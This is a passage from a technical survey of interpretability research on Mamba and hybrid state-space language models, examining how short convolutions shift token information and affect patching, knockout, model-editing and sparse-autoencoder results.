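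A previous-token head in a transformer adds its copy of the preceding token to the residual stream at [B], so a probe there could detect which token came before. In Mamba, the convolution and the scan belong to the same block, so the merged pair can go straight into the recurrent state. A probe on the residual stream at the position after [B] may therefore not detect the pair, even though that position's scan input matters most.

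### Mamba trained with and without its convolution

The two 2024 studies used models that were already trained, so they couldn't show what Mamba would have learned with a different convolution. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained many small models from scratch and varied the convolution. Their first task was associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In a short version, the model reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and should answer "3".

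To locate the stored pair, they corrupted the key in the text (the first "C"), then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second of two layers. If restoring it at the value (the "3") brings back the correct answer, the first layer has already copied the key there. If restoring it at the query (the final "C") works, the first layer has already done the whole lookup. The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models.

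| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

In attention models and in Based, which alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers, the first layer copies the key to the value's position and the second layer does the lookup. Mamba does both steps in one layer. A one-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of the questions correctly, more than a two-layer Mamba did.

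Mamba seemed to skip the pairing step, so Arora and colleagues looked inside the layer by restoring the convolution's output instead. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution had moved the key to the next key, which in our example takes "C" past "3" to "F". In the tenth, it had moved the key to the value. This is the off-by-one motif again, with the key two positions from where it started. These models were trained separately on an artificial task, so the motif can arise without large amounts of ordinary text.

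Arora and colleagues also shortened Mamba's convolution from four taps to three, two and one, and removed it altogether. Mamba learned associative recall with two or more taps and failed with one or none. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. A short convolution isn't sufficient, though, because Hyena has one with three taps and still did badly.

The other task, associative treecall, doesn't need the convolution. Its text comes from an artificial grammar in which related tokens can be several positions apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba did best with its convolution, but the widest model still reached 93.4% without it, slightly more than Based. When the convolution was removed or cut to one tap, restoring the activation at the value brought back most of the performance. The model had learned to store the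 relation at the value in the first layer and look it up in the second, as attention does. Mamba solves this task well with or without the convolution, but a single-position edit would have to target a different position in each case.

### Whether the delay is necessary

The two-tap experiment suggests that Mamba doesn't need the delay. In a single layer, a two-tap convolution can carry the key only as far as the value, so these models presumably combined the pair at the value's position.

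Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, prove that this can work. Their simplified Mamba has one layer, with no gates or activation functions and no fading of the state. It duplicates each token's vector $x_t$, and a two-tap convolution leaves one copy in place and shifts the other by one position, which gives $(x_{t-1},\ x_t)$. The layer then stores this vector under the key $x_{t-1}$ and looks things up with the current token $x_t$. After an output projection that keeps only the second half, the result is

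$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\,\langle x_{\tau-1},\, x_t\rangle$$

Suppose different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. At the second "Marie", every product is zero except the one where the previous token was also "Marie", so the sum returns "Curie". The model had already stored the pair at the position of "Curie". Perpendicular vectors for a whole vocabulary would need too much space, but Koren and colleagues show that nearly perpendicular ones are enough for recall with high probability.

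Trained models may use the later position because Mamba computes the content it stores, the key for that content and the reading vector from the same convolved vector. At the second [A], the reading vector has to represent the current token, which comes through the lag-0 tap. If training reserves most of lag 0 for reading, the content to be stored has to come through lags 1 and 2. The position after [B] is the first where both members of a pair are available at those lags. For a single name, the first such position is the one after the name. This guess would explain both 2024 results, but neither study tested it.

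Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. They examined the gradients that train a short convolution in a small artificial model with both a recurrent memory and attention. Reading from the memory pulled the convolution's taps towards lag 0 (the current token), while later attention needed information from lag 1 (the previous token). When they gave the two jobs separate parameters, the model carried more information from the previous token and its recall improved. The taps can therefore be a bottleneck when they serve two purposes, but this doesn't show that Mamba resolves the conflict by waiting one token.

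### Stored pairs in hybrid models

In a hybrid, attention can do the lookup, and the recurrent layers only have to prepare for it. Cheng and colleagues studied where those layers store the result of this preparation. They trained hybrids of 79 and 318 million parameters on web text, with one attention layer after every three DeltaNet-family layers. A typical prompt contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna", and the model should answer "Oslo".

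First they disrupted the information about "Anna" that the recurrent layers bring to the position of "Oslo". In the 79M model, this lowered the correct answer's logit by 2.71 relative to a wrong answer's. They then restored only the attention layer's key at "Oslo", which recovered 2.68 of that loss. The result was similar in the released Qwen3.5-4B, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which lost 1.44 and recovered 1.42. In the 318M model, the recovery was 83%, spread over two attention layers. Restoring the value, the query or a key at another position helped much less.

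In these hybrids, "Anna" moves one position but "Oslo" stays where it is, as in a transformer, so the off-by-one motif doesn't seem to be a general effect of short convolutions.

The team also removed individual taps from trained models, the most direct test of the convolution in the hybrid experiments. Removing the earlier lags from the value convolution changed recall very little. Removing them from the query convolution made the 79M model prefer the wrong answer on average, and it nearly or completely erased the 318M model's preference for the right one. Keeping only lags 0 and 1 preserved most of the models' ability to tell similar pairs apart by their context.

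The recurrent layer has its own query, which it uses to read from its memory. At "Oslo", the convolution mixes "Anna" into this query, and the memory already holds what the layer wrote at "Anna" one step earlier. The layer can probably read that back and add it to the residual stream at "Oslo", where the next attention layer uses it to form a key. This would explain why the recurrent layer's query matters so much at a position where the model is preparing a key.

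The tap removals used only one trained model of each size. The same team also built hybrids without recurrent layers, in which the local layers attend to just the last two or eight tokens. In these hybrids too, restoring the key at the earlier value recovered essentially all of the loss. All of these hybrids have a layer that brings in the previous token before attention looks it up, and a short convolution is only one way to do this.

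### How linear attention builds the query

The other half of the lookup is the query at the end of the prompt. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) claim in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that linear attention builds this query and ordinary attention then uses it to find the answer. By linear attention they mean any layer with a fixed-size recurrent state, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet. They studied six Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, which use Gated DeltaNet, and two Granite 4.0 models with 1 and 7 billion, which use Mamba2.

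Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and the model has to give the value of one key. To find the layer that does the lookup, Zeng and colleagues cut the network off after each layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, recall stayed at chance when the cut came before attention layer 19, and rose to two thirds of the full model's score once that layer was included.

Next they took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the last position only, they replaced the output of the three linear-attention layers before layer 19 with the output from the other prompt. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. Replacing the same layers' output at the positions of the listed pairs had no such effect, and neither did replacing the output of any other group of linear-attention layers at the last position.

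They also computed layer 19's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the three layers. Attention picked the right entry only about half the time with the altered query, but still picked it every time with the altered keys.

Removing the three layers hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, because later attention layers made up for the loss, but accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1B Granite model. The two largest Qwen models used several groups of layers, and no single group could redirect the answer. A clear bottleneck like layer 39 in Mamba-370M may therefore be a feature of smaller models. Even in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 9B, replacing one linear-attention layer at a time never changed the answer. The 1B Granite model was more like Mamba-370M, since replacing the output of layer 23 alone changed the answer in 93% of cases.

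Zeng and colleagues replaced or removed the whole output of each linear-attention layer, which combines the effects of the convolution, the recurrent state and the gates, so their results don't isolate the convolution's contribution.

In another experiment, they replaced the linear attention in the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that processes each token on its own. Recall stayed at 100%, although the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The convolutions in those three layers therefore aren't necessary for this recall task, but later layers could still use their convolutions to connect each key with its value.

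In the other experiment, they ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of the three layers before layer 19 from the first prompt to the second, and then had the model process the second prompt's own last token. This also redirected the answer in 99% of cases. The prompt ends with the beginning of an answer, "The value of mango is", followed by two asterisks. If the asterisks form one token, "mango" is only two positions before the end, within reach of a four-tap convolution. The paper mentions copying only the recurrent states, so the convolution's last inputs apparently still came from the second prompt, yet the answer followed the copied state. The last token's convolution therefore doesn't seem to be the main route for the key. Convolutions at earlier tokens may have helped to write it into the state.

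These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a lookup needs both the query, which one team emphasises, and the key, which the other does. In Qwen3.5-9B, the keys for the list may have been ready before the three layers that Zeng and colleagues removed. The prompts also differ, because "mango=wood" has a separator between key and value and "Anna Oslo" doesn't.

### A smear or a clean shift

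The table shows how far each piece of content moves before the model uses it in a lookup.

| Model | Task | Positions moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0 |
| Two-layer transformers | Pairs | Key 1, value 0 |
| Mamba-130M and 370M | Names | 1 |
| Mamba-130M | Pairs | [A] 2, [B] 1 |
| Small Mamba models trained on recall | Pairs | Key 2, value 1 |
| DeltaNet-type hybrids, 79M and 318M | Pairs | Key 1, value 0 |

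Mamba shifts names nearly cleanly, with one convolution tap carrying the name to one later position, and editing that position is usually enough to change the answer. With key-value pairs, the key and value shift by different distances and end up in the same vector. Editing the whole vector at the position after [B] therefore changes both, along with whatever the token at that position contributes.

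These results cover only the copies that affect the answer, and the convolution may well produce others. In Mamba-130M, patching the scan's input at [B] had no effect on recall, but the copy of [B] there could still be large. We know only that it couldn't replace the copy one position later, because patching that later copy alone sharply lowered the logit. The test also varied only [B], so it doesn't show whether the model uses the copy of [A] at [B]'s position.

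Testing whether the concept smears in the geometric sense requires measuring the length of each copy, $\lVert w_j \odot v \rVert$, for a direction $v$ estimated at the convolution's input. None of these papers reports these lengths. The weights of Mamba-130M and Mamba-370M are public, so the lengths would be easy to calculate for names in layer 39 or pairs in layer 17.

Copies that are not used in these tasks could matter in others. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) describes an artificial task of combining functions that Mamba solves mainly through the convolution, hardly using the scan. The evidence came from blocking connections in the scan and from moving the convolution's output into another sequence. Copies in such a task have to be useful within a few tokens, whereas in recall one well-placed copy in the recurrent state can serve the rest of the text.

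## Where factual knowledge is read and edited in Mamba

The names and pairs in the last section came from the prompt, but a model recalls other facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, from its weights. Looking up information in the prompt and recalling it from the weights can depend on different layers. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the Qwen3.5-9B hybrid after 24 of its 32 layers, it kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy at looking up pairs in the prompt, but only 47% on benchmarks of general knowledge.

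In transformers, researchers can often restore or change a stored fact at the last token of its subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". This also works in Mamba, at least in the one model tested thoroughly. However, most of the successful edits came before a convolution, so they would work whether or not the convolution spreads the subject across later tokens.

### Restoring a fact in Mamba-2.8b

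Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They patched activations from a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball", into a run with Pelé as the subject, where the answer is "soccer". They measured how much of the original probability of "basketball" this restored. The results are averages over 400 facts from six relations, including countries' capitals and companies' headquarters.

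Restoring the residual vector at a single position brought the answer back if that position was the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers, or the last token of the prompt, in the late layers. Patches at the subject's last token worked up to about layer 46 and had almost no effect afterwards, while patches at the prompt's last token restored the answer completely after that layer. This change was more abrupt than in Pythia.

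They also restored parts of the Mamba block, ten layers at a time:

| Restored activation | At the subject's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Block output | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Output of the convolution and scan together | Little effect | Strong effect |
| Gate | Weak effect | Even weaker effect |

No part of the Mamba block has a role as specialised as that of a transformer's MLP, whose outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt.

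To find out which parts use the restored subject, Sharma and colleagues again restored the residual vector at the subject's last token, but held one part of every block at that position to its value from the Pelé run. Holding any of the parts fixed weakened the recovery before about layer 27. The block output had the largest effect, followed by the gate and then the combined output of the convolution and scan. At the end of the prompt, holding the block output or the convolution and scan fixed had the largest effect in layers 47 to 50.

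The token mixer matters even at the subject's own position because the convolution's lag-0 tap and the scan both process the current token. They can therefore add information about Michael Jordan to the vector at "Jordan", as a transformer's MLP does.

This experiment doesn't show whether information about the subject also spreads to later tokens. The restored vector still enters the convolution, which can copy it to the next three positions, and the recurrent state can carry it further. Holding the scan's output fixed at "Jordan" only stops the scan from changing the residual stream there.

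### Reading a fact with a linear map

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a simple function could read the answer from the subject's last token. For each relation, they approximated the rest of the model by

$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J \mathbf{s} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector at the subject's last token and $r$ is the relation. The matrix $J$ measures how the model's output changes when $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly, averaged over five examples. The term $b$ is an offset, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor.

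The approximation gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers. So one can read facts from this position about as well in Mamba as in a similar transformer.

That is encouraging for single-position methods, but $J$ is computed by differentiating the rest of the model, including all the later convolutions, so it already accounts for any copies they make. An ordinary probe trained on activations after one of those convolutions might do worse.

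### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. It treats the matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. To make the model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron, ROME takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that produces the answer "England". In its simplest form, the edit is

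$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T} k_*}$$

This gives $W' k_* = v_*$ exactly. The output for any other key $k$ changes by the same vector multiplied by $(k_* \cdot k)/(k_* \cdot k_*)$, so an input perpendicular to $k_*$ keeps its old output, while a similar one gets much of the change. ROME's full formula also accounts for the matrix's usual inputs, so that their outputs change less.

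The edit takes its key from one position, but the model uses the edited matrix at every position, so the edit tends to apply wherever a similar key appears.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on 2,000 facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset for such edits, and scored three things. Success means that the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Generalisation means that this also happens when the question is rephrased, and specificity means that facts about similar subjects stay the same. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The paper plots the scores layer by layer without giving exact values, but the patterns differ clearly between matrices:

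| Edited matrix | What it feeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$, half of the input projection | Convolution and scan | High overall scores in a range of early to middle layers, but poor generalisation in early ones |
| $W_g$, the other half | Gate | Good generalisation in early layers, sudden failures in some middle ones, and a decline after about layer 43 |
| $W_{\text{out}}$, the output projection | Residual stream | Best overall score and generalisation, competitive specificity, and a decline after about layer 43 |

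On their project page, Sharma and colleagues describe the early-layer weakness of $W_a$ as poor specificity, but in the paper they describe it as poor generalisation. The paper's description is probably correct, because the paper discusses generalisation in more detail and links it to the patching results.

The convolution might contribute to this weakness. It carries a value inserted through $W_a$ to the next three positions, where the value mixes with the words after the subject before SiLU is applied to the sum. A rephrased question can have different words there. Edits to $W_g$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ don't go through the convolution in the same block. But $W_a$ edits did well in some later layers with the same kind of convolution, so this can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that the gate and the block output have stronger effects at the subject's last token.

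A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in the edited matrix. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* summarises work by Hase and colleagues on transformers, in which patching results didn't help predict which layer was best to edit. The decline after layer 43 is more informative, because it comes just before patches at the subject's last token stop working. By then, the model has probably already passed on the information it uses from that token, so it is too late to edit the fact there.

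### Following the subject through the layers

The patching results suggest that information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt at around layer 46. To trace this movement, Sharma and colleagues replaced chosen tokens' convolution inputs with averages, which stops information in those inputs from reaching later tokens through either the convolution or the scan. For 700 facts, they measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer.

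Blocking all of the subject's tokens did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to gather information from a multi-token subject at its last token, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes that information to later tokens. The second range agrees well with the changeover at layer 46.

Blocking only the subject's last token had little effect in very early layers, but around layers 20 and 21 the probability fell. By then the model apparently needs the complete subject at that token to recall facts about it. After layer 30 the effect was similar to that of blocking the whole subject, but weaker, so some information about the subject was still available elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues point out, for example, that "Eiffel" identifies the landmark better than "Tower" does.

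A short convolution is well suited to the early gathering. Mamba's tokenizer splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", so a four-tap convolution at "Tower" could combine all four pieces in one layer. With three working taps, as in Mamba-370M, combining them would take two layers. But the replacement also blocked the scan, which can gather the pieces too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the convolution or the scan does this.

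Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. These include the tokens immediately after the subject, which contain the convolution's copies of it. Blocking them removes whatever earlier layers copied there, so part of the fall might come from losing the subject rather than the relation.

### Why cutting one link is hard

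In a transformer, attention knockout blocks the link between two chosen tokens without affecting any others. It sets the attention score from token $q$ to an earlier token $k$ to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied this to the last token of a prompt over a sliding window of layers, and found that one transformer passes both the subject and the relation to that token in layers 10 to 20.

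Mamba's scan has a close equivalent of attention weights. For each channel, its output is a weighted sum of the convolved vectors so far, apart from a direct term for the current token:

$$y_q = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{q,k}\, c_k + D\,c_q, \qquad \alpha_{q,k} = C_q \Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} \bar{A}_i\Big) \bar{B}_k$$

It is easy to set $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero, but this removes the convolved vector from position $k$ and leaves the token's other copies in place. If we ignore SiLU for the moment, the convolution input $u_k$ contributes

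$$\sum_{j=0}^{3} \alpha_{q,k+j}\, w_j\, u_k$$

to the scan's output at a distant token $q$. The knockout removes only the term with $j = 0$.

Suppose one channel has convolution taps of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Its state keeps 90% of its content at each step, and $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are 1. If $u_k$ is 10, its four copies contribute 1.74, 1.16, 0.65 and 0.24 to the output ten tokens later. Blocking the first copy removes 46% of the total. If the model mainly uses the lag-1 copy, as it did for names in Mamba-370M, the knockout may remove almost nothing.

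Sharma and colleagues also observed this leak in Mamba-2.8b. When they subtracted only the scan's direct contribution from token $k$, the model could often still use information from that token in copying and factual recall.

The convolution therefore causes the leak, but the nonlinear steps after it make a simple correction difficult. SiLU acts on the sum of four tokens, so one can't subtract a single token's contribution exactly. Token $k$ also influences $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$, and so affects how strongly the state keeps or stores other tokens' content, even if none of token $k$'s own content remains.

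Running the block twice avoids the subtraction. The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter replaces $u_k$ before the convolution and uses the resulting scan output only at position $q$, keeping the first run's output at every other position. This blocks both routes from $k$ to $q$ within the layer and leaves other links intact. If $q$ is always the last token, the method requires little more than an extra pass through the block. Neither of the two Mamba studies reports such a test.

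### Knockout inside the scan

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, a team at Tel Aviv University set the scan's weights between chosen source tokens and the last token to zero, usually in nine consecutive layers. For Mamba2, they rewrote the scan to compute these weights explicitly. They tested on 672 CounterFact prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the main models completed correctly.

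The team tested Mamba and Mamba2 (three sizes each, from 130 million to about 2.8 billion parameters), Falcon-Mamba (7 billion) and GPT-2 (355 million to 1.5 billion). All of them became much less likely to give the right answer when the team blocked the subject in the later middle layers. In the Mamba models, the most sensitive layers began roughly 70% of the way through the network. In a 64-layer model, that is around layer 45, within the 43 to 48 range that Sharma and colleagues found by a different method.

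The other source tokens gave less uniform results:

| Blocked link to the last token | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From relation tokens | Matters in late layers | Matters in late layers | Matters most in very early layers |
| From the last token to itself | Large effects in late layers | No comparable reliance | No comparable reliance |
| From the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |

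The early dependence on relation tokens may be specific to GPT-2, since the transformer in *Paths Not Taken* received the relation in its middle layers. However, the team found that GPT-2 shares other features with Llama 3 and Mistral, such as the strong effect of the first token.

In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The researchers traced the increase in Mamba to the last layer but couldn't explain it. Removing information shouldn't normally make a model almost certain of the right answer. The edit may put the final layer into a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the size of an effect there may be poor evidence of how the unedited model works.

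The results also depend on the window size. In the 130-million-parameter models, a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the network, and blocking that many layers did more damage than in larger models. With smaller windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

The team then divided the scan's channels by how quickly they forget. Blocking the third that forgot most slowly between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the third that forgot fastest did little. The subject information that this knockout can detect therefore seems to travel mainly through long-lasting recurrent memory. The experiment doesn't measure what the convolution passes between nearby tokens.

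### The convolution's route stays open

The Tel Aviv team describes convolution as a "token-independent" operation that their method can't explain. That description is wrong for Mamba's convolution, which combines four tokens. Omitting the convolution matters because it determines which tokens' content each scan weight carries.

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, provide a way to include it. They write the token mixing of a Mamba block, channel by channel, as

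$$H = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

where $M$ contains the convolution's taps, $Z$ the scaling from SiLU, $\alpha$ the scan weights and $G$ the gate. Explanations based on this full matrix did better in their language and vision tests than an earlier version that used only $\alpha$. The knockout study uses the earlier version.

If we multiply out the matrices, the weight from token $k$ to a later token $q$ is

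$$H_{q,k} = G_q \sum_{j=0}^{3} \alpha_{q,k+j}\, Z_{k+j}\, w_j$$

as long as $k+j$ doesn't go past $q$. Setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero removes one of these four terms. It also removes content from the three tokens before $k$, because they are part of the convolved vector at $k$. The knockout therefore blocks too little of the chosen token and some of its neighbours as well.

For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token and all four taps work, the scan receives:

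| Position | Tokens in the convolved vector |
|---|---|
| "Beats" | Beats |
| "Music" | Beats, Music |
| "is" | Beats, Music, is |
| "owned" | Beats, Music, is, owned |
| "by" | Music, is, owned, by |

Blocking the subject removes the first two rows, but the other three still contain part of its name. "Music" reaches the last token directly through the lag-3 tap, without using the recurrent memory. Blocking the relation tokens removes the rows for "is" and "owned", along with the two copies of the subject in them.

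This could partly explain why relation tokens matter late in Mamba but early in GPT-2. If Mamba stores a subject one token late, as it does with names, some of the effect attributed to relation tokens would come from the subject. The timing fits, but the experiment blocked the relation tokens together, so we can't separate the effect of the first token after the subject from that of the rest.

The results still support the main conclusion that subject information moves from around the subject's positions to the last token. The probability falls when the knockout blocks those positions in the later middle layers, and leaving some routes open would normally make that fall smaller. The open routes are a bigger problem for interpreting small effects, which don't show that a token is unimportant, and for comparing adjacent tokens. With a four-tap convolution, the method can't reliably locate information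 more precisely than within a few tokens.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to about whether this knockout works. Sharma and colleagues rejected it because the model could still use a blocked token. The Tel Aviv team blocked every token of the subject in nine layers at once and looked for a fall in probability, which can occur even if some routes stay open. Blocking the whole subject also removes the copies that move between its tokens, so only the copies on the words after the subject remain.

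### Edits before and after the convolution

Edits at the subject's last token can change what Mamba recalls, but their success is weak evidence that the convolution keeps the subject's representation at that token. Restoring the residual vector at "Jordan" also restores every copy that later convolutions make from it, so the patch would work even if the model used only the copy at the next token. The same is true of a ROME edit of $W_{\text{out}}$, because it changes the residual stream before the next block's convolution.

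Sharma and colleagues found no third position where patching worked. If earlier blocks had placed a complete, usable copy of the subject in the residual stream one token later, patching that token should have worked too. However, each patch restored only one position, so they could have missed information that the model needs from several neighbouring tokens together. They could also have missed a copy that goes from the convolution straight into the recurrent state, as names and pairs do in the smaller Mamba models, without appearing in the next token's residual stream.

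Sharma and colleagues suggest that the last subject token matters in both architectures because both process text from left to right, and the end of a name is the first point where the model can recognise it. This explanation would hold with or without a convolution. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a weaker effect at the same location in models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Left-to-right processing may strengthen the pattern, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

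The missing experiment is to patch only the convolution's output in layers 43 to 48, first at the subject's last token and then at each of the next three positions. If only the first patch restored the answer, that would mean the subject enters memory at its last token. If patching one position later worked better, stored facts would show the same one-token delay as names.

A delay wouldn't prove that the convolution caused it, though. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested 100 prompts with single-token subjects. In every transformer it compared, the token immediately after the subject became more important for recall. The paper suggests that a single token gives the model too little room to assemble the fact, so the model continues at the next token. Separating this effect from the convolution's would require comparing subjects of the same length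 in Mamba and a transformer, and patching individual convolution taps in Mamba.

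## Whether features and probes stay tied to single positions

Patching shows which copy of a concept a model uses for a task. Probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations, so they can detect copies the model never uses and miss others it depends on. To interpret their results in a model with short convolutions, we have to know whether a concept appears only at its own token or also at the next few.

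A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ detects feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises large $f_i$, which leaves most features at zero for any activation. The SAE takes one vector at a time, with no input from neighbouring positions.

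### Features that respond to the same tokens

Wang and colleagues, who found the one-token delay in Mamba-130M, also compared that model's features with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block, 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose token-by-token activations had the highest Pearson correlation with it.

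The best correlation averaged 0.74. A second Pythia model with a different random seed scored only 0.76, and a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model scored 0.81, so most of the shortfall from 1 is not due to the architecture. The matching features also occurred at similar relative depths. Correlations with RWKV-169M, whose token shift also mixes neighbouring positions, were similar but slightly lower.

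Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether different architectures learn the same features, but their method also tests position. Suppose a Pythia feature has activation $a_t$ and its Mamba counterpart also responds to the previous token, with relative strength $r$:

$$m_t = a_t + r\,a_{t-1}$$

If activations at neighbouring positions are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two features is

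$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.89 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.71 for $r = 1$. It would be about zero if the Mamba feature responded only at the next position. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, which requires $r$ to be less than about a third. The Mamba counterparts of these features are therefore about as closely tied to the token as the Pythia features themselves.

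The best matches were mostly very simple features, which respond to one particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream at its own position with or without a convolution, so we would expect these features to match either way. Features for more complex concepts mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature spread equally over two positions would have a correlation in that range, but so would two features that respond to the same concept but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Matches between the two Pythia models also got worse as features became more complex, even though neither has a short convolution.

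Comparing each feature's Mamba match with its match in the second Pythia model removes some of this effect. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Mamba therefore doesn't seem to spread most of these features across neighbouring positions much more than a transformer does, although it could do so for a minority.

Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out copies at neighbouring positions, because the search keeps only the best match among about 590,000 Mamba features. If the convolution puts a rotated copy of "dog" on the next token, an SAE could represent it as a separate feature for "the previous token was dog", and the original feature would still match perfectly. The SAEs also cover only the residual stream, not the recurrent state.

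A small change to the experiment would look for delayed copies. Instead of comparing activations only at the same token, one would compute

$$\rho(k) = \mathrm{corr}\big(a^{\text{Pythia}}_t,\ a^{\text{Mamba}}_{t+k}\big)$$

for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and repeat the search. If many more Pythia features had a strong match at $k=1$ in Mamba than in the second Pythia model, those would be candidates for copies made by the convolution or the scan. Wang and colleagues report only $k=0$.

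### Several tokens at one position

Each position in the output of a four-tap convolution holds content from four tokens, so an SAE trained on that output might need up to four features for "dog", one for each lag.

In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied what this mixing makes hard to learn. They trained small Mamba2 models on sequences of eight numbers, in which a "key" is followed by two "anchors" from 1 to 4. Anchor 1 adds 5, anchor 2 adds 1, anchor 3 subtracts 2 and anchor 4 subtracts 8. The model has to apply both operations to the key, so 50 followed by anchors 1 and 2 gives 56.

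The one exception is the pair "34", which subtracts 6 instead of 10. The training data doesn't include "43". A model that works out "43" from its parts will subtract 10, while one that treats it as "34" in reverse will subtract 6. The Mamba models that learned the task mostly subtracted 10.

That could be a reasonable preference for following the rules, so the team made another version in which the order of the anchors never matters and individual rules can't explain all the pairs. Mamba got every "34" test right but still failed on "43". Models with two to six layers all had this difficulty.

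The convolution explains why. Just after the key $q$ and the anchors "34", ignoring SiLU, the convolved vector at the second anchor contains

$$w_0 \odot x_4 + w_1 \odot x_3 + w_2 \odot x_q$$

and for "43" the first two terms become $w_0 \odot x_3 + w_1 \odot x_4$. The two vectors are the same only if $w_0$ and $w_1$ are equal in every channel where the anchors differ. When the team fixed all the convolution weights at 1, a five-layer model switched to treating "43" like "34". When they added a convolution to a transformer's queries, keys and values, they report that it showed a preference similar to Mamba's for working out the answer from the parts.

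The team also measured the angles between the taps. In a two-layer model, the taps were nearly perpendicular both before and after training, so if a concept is spread evenly over the channels, its copies at different lags are also nearly perpendicular. This supports the idea that rotated copies let a model identify which token a concept came from, but the model was only 32 channels wide before the block's expansion. Since the taps were nearly perpendicular from the start, training may simply have left them that way.

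The second task requires matching a sequence with its reverse. The model reads five of the six possible orders of three numbers, separated by other numbers, and then one of the five in reverse. It must output the position of the unreversed version in the list. Random tokens before the query put the list out of reach of the convolutions alone, so the model must use the scan. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but performed at chance on the test examples, while a two-layer transformer did much better.

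We can see the difficulty from the convolved vectors. Suppose the answer is "28 92 37" and the query is "37 92 28". At the last number of each sequence, leaving out the separator, these become

$$w_0 \odot x_{37} + w_1 \odot x_{92} + w_2 \odot x_{28} \quad\text{and}\quad w_0 \odot x_{28} + w_1 \odot x_{92} + w_2 \odot x_{37}$$

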